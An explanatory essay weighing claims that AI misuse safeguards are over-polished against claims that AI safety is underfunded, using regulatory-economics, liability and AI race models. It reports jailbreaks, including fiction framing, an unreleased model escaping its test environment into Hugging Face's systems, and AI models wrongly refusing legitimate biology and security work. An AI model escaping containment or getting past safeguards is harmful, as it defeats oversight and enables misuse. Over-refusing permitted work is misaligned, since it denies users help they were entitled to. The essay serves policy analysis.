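# Whether AI Safeguards Are Over-Polished or Underfunded

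## The two complaints and how both could be true

AI safety is the work of preventing AI systems from causing serious harm. The companies that build the most capable systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, do a good deal of it, and universities, government institutes and charities also take part. The work includes limiting what chatbots tell the public about viruses, testing new models for dangerous abilities before release, keeping AI agents (systems that act on their own through software tools) off networks they should not touch, and researching why models sometimes pursue goals their makers never intended.

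Two complaints about AI safety work grew louder during 2026. The over-polishing complaint is that companies keep tightening narrow protections against misuse long after this has stopped doing much good, and that honest users suffer for it. The underfunding complaint is that the world spends far too little on AI safety given what could go wrong. Both can be true because AI safety consists of very different activities, so the total effort can be too small even if one activity gets too much.

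### Terms

A safeguard is any measure that stops an AI system from causing harm or limits the harm it causes. Ordinary users mostly encounter safeguards that turn requests away. Developers train the model to decline certain requests, and they add a safety classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The user usually sees a short refusal message, but the refusal can be subtler. TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* reported that when a request triggers the safeguards on Fable, Anthropic's most capable model for the general public when it came out in June 2026, an older and weaker model answers instead.

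A wrongful refusal, or false positive, blocks a legitimate request. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) collected several from early July, when users posted screenshots of Fable blocking questions about caterpillars, mitochondria and open problems in cancer research. Anthropic told one user in a notice attached to the answer that its safeguards were "intentionally broad right now". A jailbreak is the opposite failure, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak works for a specific task and a universal one for a whole class of harmful tasks. Researchers at Cisco, the networking company, got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation that Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*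 summarised.

Refusals and jailbreaks mostly concern misuse, in which a person uses an AI system to do harm. Misalignment is a separate problem, in which the system itself pursues aims or takes actions its developers did not intend, even if no user means harm. A filter on biology questions does almost nothing about misalignment. Research on how training shapes a model's goals helps, as do monitoring what agents do and containment, which limits an agent's access to resources such as networks, files and accounts.

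### The complaint that safeguards are over-polished

Security researchers have an especially direct complaint. To close a hole in a network, they have to understand how an intruder would use it, so they ask the same questions an attacker would. *Defensive Refusal Bias*, by Campbell, Kale and colleagues, names the problem and finds that safety-trained models tend to refuse authorised defensive work when the request is worded like an attack. Its evidence is 2,390 real examples from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, an American contest for student teams. OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* extends the complaint to people who attack systems to find the weak points before intruders do.

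*The safety penalty*, by Cisco's threat-research group Talos, uses its title as the name for this burden and argues that only defenders bear it. Its main example is from July 2026, when an unreleased OpenAI model under test broke out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to do the forensic work, and the staff lost time switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download and run). An attacker could have started with GLM-5.2. Talos adds that most defenders lack the skill to make that switch in the middle of a crisis.

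Biologists report similar problems. According to Digital Trends, Claude's restrictions got in the way of researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a more controlled but tiny test. The blogger and a molecular biologist asked several models to research a lab method that breaks open the human cells in a patient's sample, leaving mostly the DNA of whatever is infecting the patient. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Every other model answered, including four open-weight ones, and the biologist gave 85% to an answer from DeepSeek that cost five cents. One prompt and one judge are little evidence of how often this happens, but the test does show that substitution, in which a blocked user gets the same help from another model or source, can be very cheap.

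Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post by an anonymous biologist, goes further. The biologist argues that all technology can be used for good and bad ends, so anyone who wants to restrict a new tool should first show with data that its balance of harm and benefit is unusually bad. The post is a polemic, and it shifts between two different targets, company filters and government regulation.

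According to the over-polishing argument, a broad filter mostly catches honest people because nearly all users are honest. The few who are dangerous can jailbreak the model or go elsewhere, so the filter removes only a little uplift, which is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the best alternative available. Each further tightening then prevents less harm and blocks more ordinary work.

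The step about uplift is the most open to challenge. *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (Schneier on Security, 2026) raises a concern about people who gain an ability without the long training that used to come with it. Many virus researchers know how to make a weapon, but almost none make one, partly because their years of training also instil a code of conduct. An AI adviser provides the knowledge without that training. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) reports the company's statement that it has already blocked multiple accounts whose use of its models could have supported biological weapons.

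Experts disagreed about those cases, and Wain-Hobson collected their reactions in *Anthropic Park 2*. The virologist Marc Eloit thought everything in them could have been done without AI, though he granted that AI puts the protocols within reach of more people. Another scientist called the work basic research and worried about companies deciding which science may proceed. Wain-Hobson replied that the users in all five published cases had tried to hide who they were and get around the guardrails, which is odd behaviour for people doing basic research. That is a fair point against reading every block as a mistake, but it does not establish how much the blocks slowed anyone down.

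### The complaint that safety gets too little money

The largest estimates of how much to spend come from economists. Charles Jones of Stanford starts from the roughly $10 million that the US government uses as the value of a statistical life when it writes safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to one person, more than a year of American output per head (about $86,000). Reasoning this way, he concludes that the United States should spend at least 1% of its GDP, over $310 billion a year, on reducing AI risk, as Gilson (2026) reported for Stanford's business school. "The right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now," Jones said. Because he applies the argument to a 1% risk, it does not require catastrophe to be likely.

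Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)* by comparing human welfare across scenarios that range from abundance to extinction. They describe "an alarming underinvestment" in safety and alignment research. "P(doom)" is the field's slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe such as extinction.

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company ties, in which 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. An earlier round of the same survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, 2024), found broad agreement on this point among 2,778 researchers. Researchers can agree on a higher priority without agreeing on how much to spend or which safety research to fund.

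Some of the criticism comes from inside the industry or close to it. Jon Benton, who left Anthropic in the late summer of 2026, accused AI companies of "underinvesting in safety", according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, estimated the companies' safety staffing and compared it to a rounding error beside the money that goes into making models more powerful. Records of actual spending are patchy, but by Anthropic's own count, safety work took about 6% of its AI research computing in a sample week in July 2026 (Soni, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*).

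Whether the two complaints conflict depends partly on which danger the extra money is meant to address. Growiec and Prettner model a takeover by misaligned AI and deliberately leave out accidents and misuse. They also say that by alignment they do not mean the current practice of training chatbots to produce fewer unwanted outputs, so their argument for more money does not support making chatbots stricter. Likewise, a biologist who complains that a chatbot won't answer a question about cell membranes is not claiming that research on the goals of future systems gets too much money. The complaints do overlap in Jones's argument, which also covers misuse. One of his two worst cases is an AI-designed virus in the wrong hands, and the money he calls for might pay for biology filters.

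### Total, division and the next dollar

How much a field spends is a separate question from how it divides the money. Judging the division requires distinguishing average from marginal returns. The average return is the total harm prevented divided by the total money spent, and the marginal return is the harm that the next dollar or hour prevents. A programme with a high average return can still have a very low marginal return.

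Suppose a company spends $10 million a year on a filter against dangerous biology requests. The first million stops 60 harmful attempts, the second stops 25, the third stops 9, and the remaining seven million stop 6. That is an average of 10 attempts per million dollars, but the last seven million stop fewer than one per million. Suppose also that the company spends nothing on containing its own agents, and that the first million spent there would prevent as much harm as stopping 20 of those attempts. Moving one million from the filter to containment would then prevent far more harm at no extra cost. If the next ten million spent on containment would do nearly as well, the company's total spending is also too low, and both complaints are true.

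| | Money well divided | Money badly divided |
|---|---|---|
| **Total too low** | Every area is short, and the next dollar does about as much good in one as in another. Only the underfunding complaint holds. | One area has gone past the point of usefulness while others lack basics. Both complaints hold. |
| **Total adequate** | Neither complaint holds. | Only the over-polishing complaint holds, and moving money is enough to fix it. |

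Stephen Breyer, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, called the fault in the right-hand column "tunnel vision", which means pursuing one hazard so far that the last gains cost more than they are worth. This can happen even when the budget is small.

The invented example doesn't settle the real case, for two reasons. First, counting attempts is too crude, because some could do far more harm than others. The better measure is expected loss, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. If one of the six attempts stopped by the last seven million dollars would have started an epidemic, that money may have been the best the company spent. A falling catch rate is therefore weak evidence of over-polishing where the remaining harms could be catastrophic, and those are the areas where companies defend their strictest filters.

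Widening a filter costs a company very little, but a researcher may lose an afternoon to it, and that loss appears in no safety budget. Underfunding may also cause some of the over-blocking. Matt Suiche, a security specialist, told TechCrunch that Fable's filter "seems to be keyword based". He was guessing from outside, but if he is right, a more precise classifier would help, and building one takes money and skilled staff. Haste may matter too, since Anthropic told users that the broad filters allowed it to release stronger capabilities sooner.

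The underfunding argument also leaves out what the next dollar of AI safety work would buy. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who compare ways of doing good, is titled *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*. An OOM is an order of magnitude, so the alleged shortfall is more than a thousandfold. One commenter objected that the best global health charities save a life for about $5,000, some 2,000 times less than the $10 million in the argument. The two figures are not quite comparable, because $10 million is the most a life-saving measure could be worth to the people it protects, while $5,000 is what one such measure costs. But the commenter was right to ask about cost, because knowing that a great deal would be worth paying does not tell us what more spending would achieve. Jones's own results show why this matters. Across 10 million simulations,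 the best level of spending came out at slightly over 8% of GDP, yet in about a third of them it was zero, either because the risk was negligible or because the spending would not have worked.

### What each complaint predicts

Each complaint implies things that someone could go and check. If companies have over-polished their misuse safeguards, one should find the following:

1. The cost per harm prevented rises steeply with each round of hardening. Stress tests can check this when testers record how many hours a jailbreak takes before and after a change. If a modest effort still multiplies the hours, the work has not yet run into diminishing returns.
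2. Wrongful refusals grow faster than correct ones. Refusal benchmarks, which mix legitimate requests with harmful ones, measure both.
3. Blocked users find equal help elsewhere at little cost. Side-by-side comparisons of models test the "equal" part, and trials that set people a task with and without an AI system measure uplift directly.

If safety as a whole is short of money, one should find these:

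4. Cheap and well-understood measures are missing where they would matter. Incident reports are the natural evidence, together with statements from people who know the companies' practice. Two researchers who co-wrote a paper with senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic said that in many cases the labs had not put safeguards on models in internal use, as Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reported. In October 2026, 463 experts, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, asked developers to keep models with hacking skills physically or logically cut off from outside networks by default, according to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet*. That is hardly an exotic request.
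5. Additional money or computing power would still buy a large reduction in risk. Trials, expert forecasts and economic models bear on this. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a lab that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. With a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, shifting computing power from customers to safety work, most of it early, lowers the chance to 51%; a 25% chance falls to 14%. Those results depend on what the model assumes about how quickly safety research pays off, so they illustrate a large untaken gain without proving that one exists.
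6. Specialists can name neglected areas where progress looks feasible. In *Expert Survey*, 53 experts rated 105 areas of technical safety and security research for importance and tractability, and early warning and monitoring of AI risks came out among the most promising. Ratings like these help with dividing a budget and say little about its proper size.

Spending records are relevant to both complaints, but the size of a budget does not show whether more money would help or whether the last dollar spent on filters did any good. Counting disasters will not help much either, because a year without an AI-assisted epidemic could mean either that the filters worked or that nobody capable tried to cause one.

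## Why safety work can run past the point of usefulness

Government regulators ran into this problem decades before AI companies did. The best-known account is Breyer's *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), which describes how American agencies handle small health risks, such as traces of an industrial chemical in soil. Breyer, then a federal appeals judge, had ruled on such a case himself. He wrote that "well-meaning, intelligent regulators" could try to do their jobs sensibly and still "bring about counterproductive results" (quoted in Todd Zubler's 1994 review, also titled *Breaking the Vicious Circle*).

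### Tunnel vision and the last ten percent

Breyer found two other faults in these agencies besides tunnel vision. He thought they chose their priorities almost at random, because publicity decided which risks got attention. He cited a 1990 study by advisers to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which found that the public worried a great deal about industrial pollution of rivers and very little about radon, an invisible radioactive gas, while the agency's experts ranked the two the other way round. He also thought the agencies were inconsistent, because they put very different values on a life and overlooked risks that their own rules created. Zubler repeats Breyer's example of sewage rules that were meant to save one life every five years but would have caused two extra cancer deaths every year by encouraging people to burn the waste.

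A federal judge's talk, published by the D.C. Bar, describes Breyer's finding as a general mismatch in which agencies corrected some risks at extravagant cost and neglected others. People now make both complaints about AI safety.

Christopher DeMuth, who oversaw regulation at the White House budget office under Reagan, had already described how tunnel vision affects costs. Zubler quotes him as saying that regulators fear "a conspicuous disaster" above all, so they demand the removal of 95% of a risk when removing 90% would cost half as much. Suppose the stricter rule costs $100 million. Removing the first 90 percentage points of risk then costs $50 million, or about $0.6 million per point. Removing the last five costs another $50 million, or $10 million per point, which is 18 times as much.

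Breyer illustrated what he called the problem of "the last 10 percent" with a waste dump in southern New Hampshire. One company, International Minerals & Chemical, had already spent about $2.6 million cleaning its part of the site, and the EPA wanted further work that would cost another $9.3 million. According to Breyer's book, as quoted in Flatt's review *Breaking the Vicious Circle*, the soil was already clean enough for children to eat small amounts of it on 70 days a year without significant harm. The further work would have raised that to 245 days, but the site was a swamp and no children played there.

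The figures in Breyer's 1990 opinion in *United States v. Ottati & Goss Inc* allow a rough check. Lifetime exposure to soil containing seven parts per million of volatile compounds such as benzene carried a cancer risk of about one in 100,000. The EPA's preferred standard of one part per million would have brought the risk close to one in a million, a reduction of about nine in a million. At the $10 million per life behind Jones's estimate, a generous figure for the 1980s, that reduction is worth about $90 per person. More than 100,000 people would have had to spend their lives exposed to the soil to justify spending $9.3 million. The true number is lower because the money would also have removed more PCBs, another group of industrial chemicals that can cause cancer, but it is still far more than the number of people anyone expected to live in the swamp.

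The appeals court accepted the looser standard for PCBs, but it did not accept that the company had met even the looser standard for the volatile compounds. A contractor had dug 62 test pits, and the soil in 33 of them exceeded ten parts per million, often by ten times or more. Breyer's opinion sent that part of the cleanup back to the lower court. The talk published by the D.C. Bar says the appeals court agreed that no extra cleanup was needed, but that is not true of the volatile compounds. The figures of 70 and 245 days come from a calculation about PCBs alone. An argument about the last ten percent of the work depends on evidence that the first ninety percent has been done.

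Flatt criticizes the example on different grounds. He points out that all children swallow some soil from their hands and that a swamp can be an attractive place to play. Children also return to the same spots, and New England weather lets them play outside on closer to 245 days a year than 70. He grants that the cleanup may not have been worth the money at this site, but he objects that Breyer made a defensible safety assumption sound ridiculous and then treated one odd case as proof of a general failure. Adam Finkel went further in 1995, calling the book an "environmental misdiagnosis" in the title of a reply that ran to more than 80 pages.

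### What it costs to save a life

Breyer had evidence beyond a single anecdote. In 1986 John Morrall, an economist at the White House budget office, published a table of the cost per life saved of 44 federal safety rules. The costs ran from $100,000 to $72 billion, and a third of the rules cost more than $100 million per life. Many of the cheapest measures in such tables are mundane. *The Cost of Various Risk-Reducing Regulations Per Life Saved*, a table in 1984 dollars, lists safer car steering columns as saving 1,300 lives a year at about $100,000 per life, and automatic restraints and seat belts as saving 1,850 at about $300,000 per life. Breyer compared a rule on fire protection in aircraft cabins, at about $100,000 per life, with a hazardous-waste rule at $4.2 billion.

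The largest comparison, *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995), converted published estimates for 587 measures to a common unit, the cost of one extra year of life. Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion per year of life. The median was $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for injury prevention and $2.8 million for controls on toxic substances, so the typical toxin control cost nearly 150 times as much per year of life as the typical medical measure. In a follow-up covering 185 of the measures, Tengs and her co-author John Graham calculated that dividing the same total spending better would save 60,200 more lives a year.

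*Regulatory costs of mythic proportions* (1998), by the Georgetown law professor Lisa Heinzerling, traces the figures in Morrall's table to their sources. Many of the costliest rules in the table had never taken effect, often because the agencies had decided that they cost too much. Morrall had also replaced some official risk estimates with lower ones and discounted future lives by 10% for each year before a rule would save them. Discounting reduced the 11.7 lives a year that he expected an arsenic rule to save to about 0.35, which raised the rule's cost per life more than thirtyfold. Without his adjustments, all but two of the 44 rules cost less than $5 million per life.

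Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, found the same problem in the larger study. Nine of its ten most expensive measures were toxin controls, and no agency had put any of the nine into force. The most expensive, a limit on chloroform from paper mills at $99 billion per year of life saved, had never reached the proposal stage. Of the 90 environmental measures in the follow-up, 79 never took effect. Nobody was spending money on these measures, so moving it elsewhere could not save anyone. Tengs replied that some firms might have taken the measures voluntarily, which Heinzerling thought implausible for such expensive controls. The list also counted some measures several times at very different costs. One analyst put arsenic controls at glass plants at $2.3 million per year of life saved and another at $51 million.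 The studies counted only quantifiable deaths, so they left out the other illnesses and damage to nature that toxin controls prevent.

Heinzerling says that whether to discount future lives and how to act on uncertain evidence are questions of values, and she does not claim that her figures are simply the true ones. Tengs denied that the studies were an analysis of what regulators do. In a later table, the White House budget office (OMB) noted that the older figures rested on analyses from the 1970s and 1980s. It listed ten rules from 1995 to 2000, including an air-pollution rule for oil refineries that saved more money than it cost.

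The billion-dollar figures are therefore poor evidence that agencies routinely wasted billions. Still, even by Heinzerling's estimates, a rule at nearly $5 million per life saved costs almost fifty times as much as one at $100,000, and the waste-site records show that an agency went to court for a very expensive last step. Her findings also show that many of the worst ideas were rejected because someone with authority compared the cost with the benefit, a point Breyer's admirers tend to pass over.

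### Four conditions for over-tightening

The regulatory cases suggest that one reason safety work can go too far is that a group answers for a single hazard and nothing else. Such a group has every reason to keep reducing that hazard, without any incentive to consider what else the money could do. An AI company that gives dangerous biology to one team and hacking to another recreates this arrangement, at least if it judges each team only by failures in its own area. Outsiders rarely learn how companies divide the work, so it is hard to say how common this is. Companies do have an advantage over the American government, because the same executives oversee every team and can move staff between them. To provide similar oversight in government, Breyer had to propose a new body of civil servants with authority across agencies.

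Blame matters as well, as DeMuth saw. A jailbreak is a conspicuous failure because anyone can publish one, the company's name is on it, and a journalist can reproduce it the same afternoon. Weak containment of a company's own agents is invisible until an agent gets out, as one did when OpenAI's unreleased model broke into Hugging Face. Jailbreaks correspond to the polluted river in this comparison, and weak containment to the radon. Fable 5's suspension in June 2026 and the related patch offer a way to test this explanation. Wrongful refusals are more visible than the costs of most regulation, since users post screenshots of them, but a company probably fears jokes about refusals less than a headline about a virus.

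An agency also has little reason to hold back when someone else pays. In New Hampshire, the EPA wanted the company to pay for the extra cleanup, and Breyer remarked that the dispute was probably about who should pay for making the site "extremely clean". A strict AI filter likewise mostly burdens the people it blocks, and refusal benchmarks measure how often it blocks legitimate users. The filter may also create new risk, as the sewage rules did. Someone whom Claude turns away can download an open-weight model and run it privately, where no company watches for misuse, which makes that person harder to detect.

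Finally, when a hazard is easy to measure, people are tempted to keep improving the number indefinitely. One argument for the EPA's standard of one part per million was that officials could easily check whether a company had met it. AI companies can count how many known jailbreaks still work, or measure what share of a fixed set of harmful test prompts their classifiers block, and these figures can improve every month. Hardly anyone can observe whether a filter stopped a person who would really have built a weapon, so a team that needs to show progress will work on the figures it has. A company can largely avoid this problem by also tracking its wrongful refusals and giving the two numbers equal weight.

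AI misuse safeguards clearly meet the conditions about blame and measurement, and partly meet the one about costs. But no outside body reviews whether a company's filter has become too strict, the way courts and cost reviews checked the EPA, so the market is the main limit.

### Where AI differs from a waste dump

The EPA does not lose business when it demands cleaner soil, but an AI company does when a rival answers a question that its own model refused. Competition should therefore prevent a good deal of over-tightening, and it could easily push companies towards filters that are too weak. It protects small groups of users least. Virologists and professional hackers are a tiny share of any chatbot's customers, and a company might sensibly prefer losing them all to risking one scandal. Strictness can also help a company commercially if broad filters let it release a stronger product sooner,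 as Anthropic has claimed.

Attackers also adapt and look for the gaps that remain, which is a bigger problem for the comparison with contaminated soil. A cleanup that removes 90% of a chemical removes roughly 90% of the exposure, but a filter that blocks 90% of jailbreak attempts may hardly reduce the danger from someone who keeps trying. If each attempt has the same independent chance *p* of getting through, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 10% and 20 attempts, that is 88%.

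| Chance that one attempt gets through | Success with 1 attempt | Success with 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no filter) | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 10% | 88% |
| 1% | 1% | 18% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 2% |

For a casual user who tries once, returns diminish as Breyer would expect. The first round of tightening cuts the chance of success by 90 points, the second by 9 and the third by less than one. For a persistent user, the first round cuts it by only 12 points and the second by 70, so most of the protection can come from the last ten percent.

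Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from their failures and share what works, so the table, if anything, overstates how well the filter works. The company can also get much of the same protection with less work by closing an account after two or three blocked requests, which forces a persistent user to start again with a new account or give up. The calculation matters only if the attacker cannot get equal help from another model.

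A small problem can also be evidence of a larger one. The New Hampshire company argued that the high readings might come from hot spots the size of a softball, which could hurt nobody. Breyer took the argument seriously and rejected it only because the high readings turned up in more than half of the pits and often spread through much of the soil in them. A jailbreak can likewise be isolated or widespread. Suppose someone gets a model to explain how to pick a lock by framing the request as a scene in a novel. The answer is harmless, and blocking questions about locks would waste effort. But the trick might also work on questions about nerve agents. If so, it is close to a universal jailbreak and deserves urgent attention. The developer can find out by trying the trick on a few dozen other tasks, which takes far less work than tightening the filter and shows whether the filter needs tightening.

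## Why catastrophic technology risks attract too little money

In 2004 Richard Posner, another American appeals judge, made the opposite complaint to Breyer's. His *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* argued that governments neglected nearly all the disasters that could kill a large share of humanity, such as asteroid strikes, engineered epidemics and abrupt climate change. NASA was then spending about $4 million a year on the search for dangerous asteroids, less than half of what the EPA had wanted one company to spend cleaning up a swamp in New Hampshire.

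The EPA was legally required to clean up the swamp and could bill someone else for it. Few catastrophic risks have an agency with such a duty, and whoever pays to reduce one usually receives only a small part of the benefit. Companies and governments both face this problem, in different ways.

### Harm that falls on other people

Economists call a cost that one party imposes on others an externality. A company considering a safeguard compares its price with the losses the company itself would avoid, and it ignores harm to strangers unless something makes it count that harm. Liability law is the usual remedy. If courts make a company pay for all the damage it causes, it has as much reason to prevent the damage as the victims do.

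Legal liability gives a company enough reason to be careful only if the company can pay for the harm it causes. Lawyers call a party "judgment proof" when it lacks the money to pay what a court orders. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone who owns $30,000 and causes $100,000 of harm. He loses everything he has, as he would if he had caused only $30,000 of harm, so the other $70,000 gives him no reason to be careful. Similarly, an electricity company with assets of $100 million may spend too little on safety at a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

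In Shavell's model, *x* is the cost of taking care, *p*(*x*) is the probability of an accident, which falls as care rises, and *L* is the loss if an accident happens. Society does best when *x* + *p*(*x*)·*L* is as small as possible. A party whose assets *y* are less than *L* instead minimises *x* + *p*(*x*)·*y*, if it cares only about its average gain and loss.

Suppose an AI company is worth $1 trillion and its systems have a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion of harm. A safeguard that costs $2 billion a year would halve that chance.

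| | Society | The company |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the harm occurs | $10 trillion | $1 trillion at most |
| Expected yearly loss without the safeguard | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| Expected yearly loss with the safeguard | $5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Yearly value of the safeguard | $5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Value minus the $2 billion cost | +$3 billion | −$1.5 billion |

The company turns down the safeguard, although its benefit to society is two and a half times its price. Buying it would make commercial sense only if the company were worth at least $4 trillion. Even the $0.5 billion benefit to the company is an upper limit, because the company loses everything only if the victims can prove who harmed them and collect in full.

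The table assumes strict liability, under which a company pays whenever its systems cause harm. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. A company that installs the required safeguard then escapes liability, which in this example saves it $1 billion a year, compared with $0.5 billion under strict liability. A $0.8 billion safeguard would pay for itself under negligence but not under strict liability, which is why Shavell found the judgment-proof problem less severe under negligence. The $2 billion safeguard would still cost the company more than it saves. The negligence rule also requires courts to know what a careful AI developer does, and developers themselves disagree about that.

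People who run AI companies would suffer in a catastrophe too, but this changes the calculation less than one might expect. Suppose a catastrophe would kill all 5,000 of a company's employees, and the company values each life at $10 million, Jones's estimate. That adds $50 billion to its loss and $25 million a year to the value of halving the risk. Many people in the industry also care about strangers, and some joined it because they worried about these risks, so companies may well spend more than the formula predicts, but that extra spending depends on goodwill.

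Unlimited liability doesn't guarantee that a company can pay for a disaster or will take care to prevent one. Japanese law makes the operator of a nuclear plant liable without limit, but the Fukushima accident of 2011 cost far more than the operator, TEPCO, could pay, and the state took majority control of the company in 2012. In 2016 the government put the total cost at ¥21.5 trillion, then about $190 billion. TEPCO's engineers had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could reach the site, but the company had built no defences against one by the time of the accident. Its managers may have doubted the calculation, so the case doesn't prove that they were counting on the limit to their losses.

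Proposals to control AI through liability face a difficulty because developers cannot pay more than they own. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) models the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. Tan concludes that the race stops only if developers bear the losses from ruin themselves, and derives how much private liability would make waiting worthwhile. If that amount exceeds what a developer owns, a court can still order the payment, but the excess does not add to the deterrent.

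### What insurance can and cannot do

A government could instead require companies to insure themselves against harm they couldn't afford to pay for. Few would buy this insurance voluntarily. If Shavell's man with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven tenths of his premium would pay for losses that his victims would otherwise bear. For the AI company, a fair premium on $10 trillion of cover would be $10 billion a year, and nine tenths of it would pay for harm that the company would otherwise never have to pay for.

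Compulsory insurance can correct underspending on safety when the insurer can see what precautions the company takes. The premium falls from $10 billion to $5 billion once the safeguard is in place, so the company spends $2 billion on it. When the insurer can't see the precautions, the premium stays at $10 billion whatever the company does, and the company has no financial reason to spend anything on safety. It would refuse even a $100 million version of the safeguard that it would have bought if it were uninsured, with $1 trillion of its own at stake.

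Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, draws the same distinction and adds that both requirements can keep out small firms that would have done more good than harm. For AI, an insurer would need to know how well a laboratory contains its agents and how it tests models before its own staff use them, but outsiders currently see little of either.

An insurer must also be willing to sell the policy. Insurers can cover car crashes because thousands of drivers pay premiums in a year when only a few crash. A global catastrophe would hit most of an insurer's customers at once and leave too little premium money to pay the claims. The American nuclear industry had a milder version of this problem in 1957. A government study estimated that a severe reactor accident could cause up to $7 billion in property damage, and private insurers together offered $60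 million of cover. Congress added $500 million of public money and capped the industry's liability at the total of $560 million, or 8% of the worst-case estimate.

Shavell also considered other remedies. A regulator can order precautions directly, which works no matter how poor the company is. But the regulator has to know which precautions to order, and a company that follows the rules still doesn't pay for the remaining risk. Criminal penalties apply to managers personally, but prosecutions are expensive. Courts can also extend liability to a richer party that controls the company, such as a parent firm. In the example, a backer worth $3 trillion that shared the liability in full would raise the assets at stake to $4 trillion, just enough to justify the $2 billion safeguard.

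### Races in which caution costs the lead

The analysis so far has assumed that the company has no competitors. A company with rivals has to spend money on a safeguard and may also lose its lead while installing it.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents an early model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random skill level between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The model also includes enmity, *e*, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind if a rival succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

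Suppose that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. Each of the *n* teams then expects to win 1/*n* of the time. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *s* × *e*. The cost is a slightly higher risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance at *s* = µ/(*n* × *e*), or at full safety if that comes to more than 1. If µ and *e* are both 1, two teams settle at a safety level of one half and five teams at one fifth. The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

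| | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Full enmity, nobody knows any team's skill | 50% | 80% |
| Full enmity, everyone knows every team's skill | 67% | 83% |
| Half enmity, nobody knows any team's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Half enmity, everyone knows every team's skill | 42% | 67% |

The model leaves out regulators and partial failures, so its percentages aren't forecasts. The direction of each effect is more useful. More rivals and more hostility raise the danger, but if each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal, extra teams can lower it, because the winner is then likely to be a strong team that had no need to cut corners. Knowing about rivals raises the danger in this model because a leader who sees a rival close behind takes more risk to stay ahead.

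In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of doom but slows the firm down. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off.

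A firm can rationally join a race to build AGI even if it wouldn't build AGI without rivals. As an invented example, suppose AGI is worth 10 to the winner if all goes well, and there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe in which every firm loses 100. A firm with no rivals expects 0.8 × 10 − 20, or −12, so it doesn't build. If a rival is certain to build, a firm that stays out expects −20, because the catastrophe would still reach it. If it joins with an even chance of winning, and one more competitor doesn't raise the risk, it expects 0.8 × 5 − 20, or −16, so it joins. Dziuda gives the same explanation in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*.

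In the model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. With few firms, it also makes AGI safer when it arrives, but with too many, it makes AGI more dangerous. So even if safeguards are underfunded, a larger budget for the industry may not make AI safer unless something ensures that the money is spent on safety.

Faster safety research alone may not end a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any moment while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's technology gets ahead of that knowledge. The model has several equilibria, which are patterns of behavior that neither firm gains by leaving on its own. In some, firms that are level with each other pause when their technology is slightly ahead of safety knowledge. In another, both firms always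 race at full speed. If the danger grows in proportion to the gap between technology and safety knowledge, this racing equilibrium survives even when safety knowledge advances almost as fast as the firms can build.

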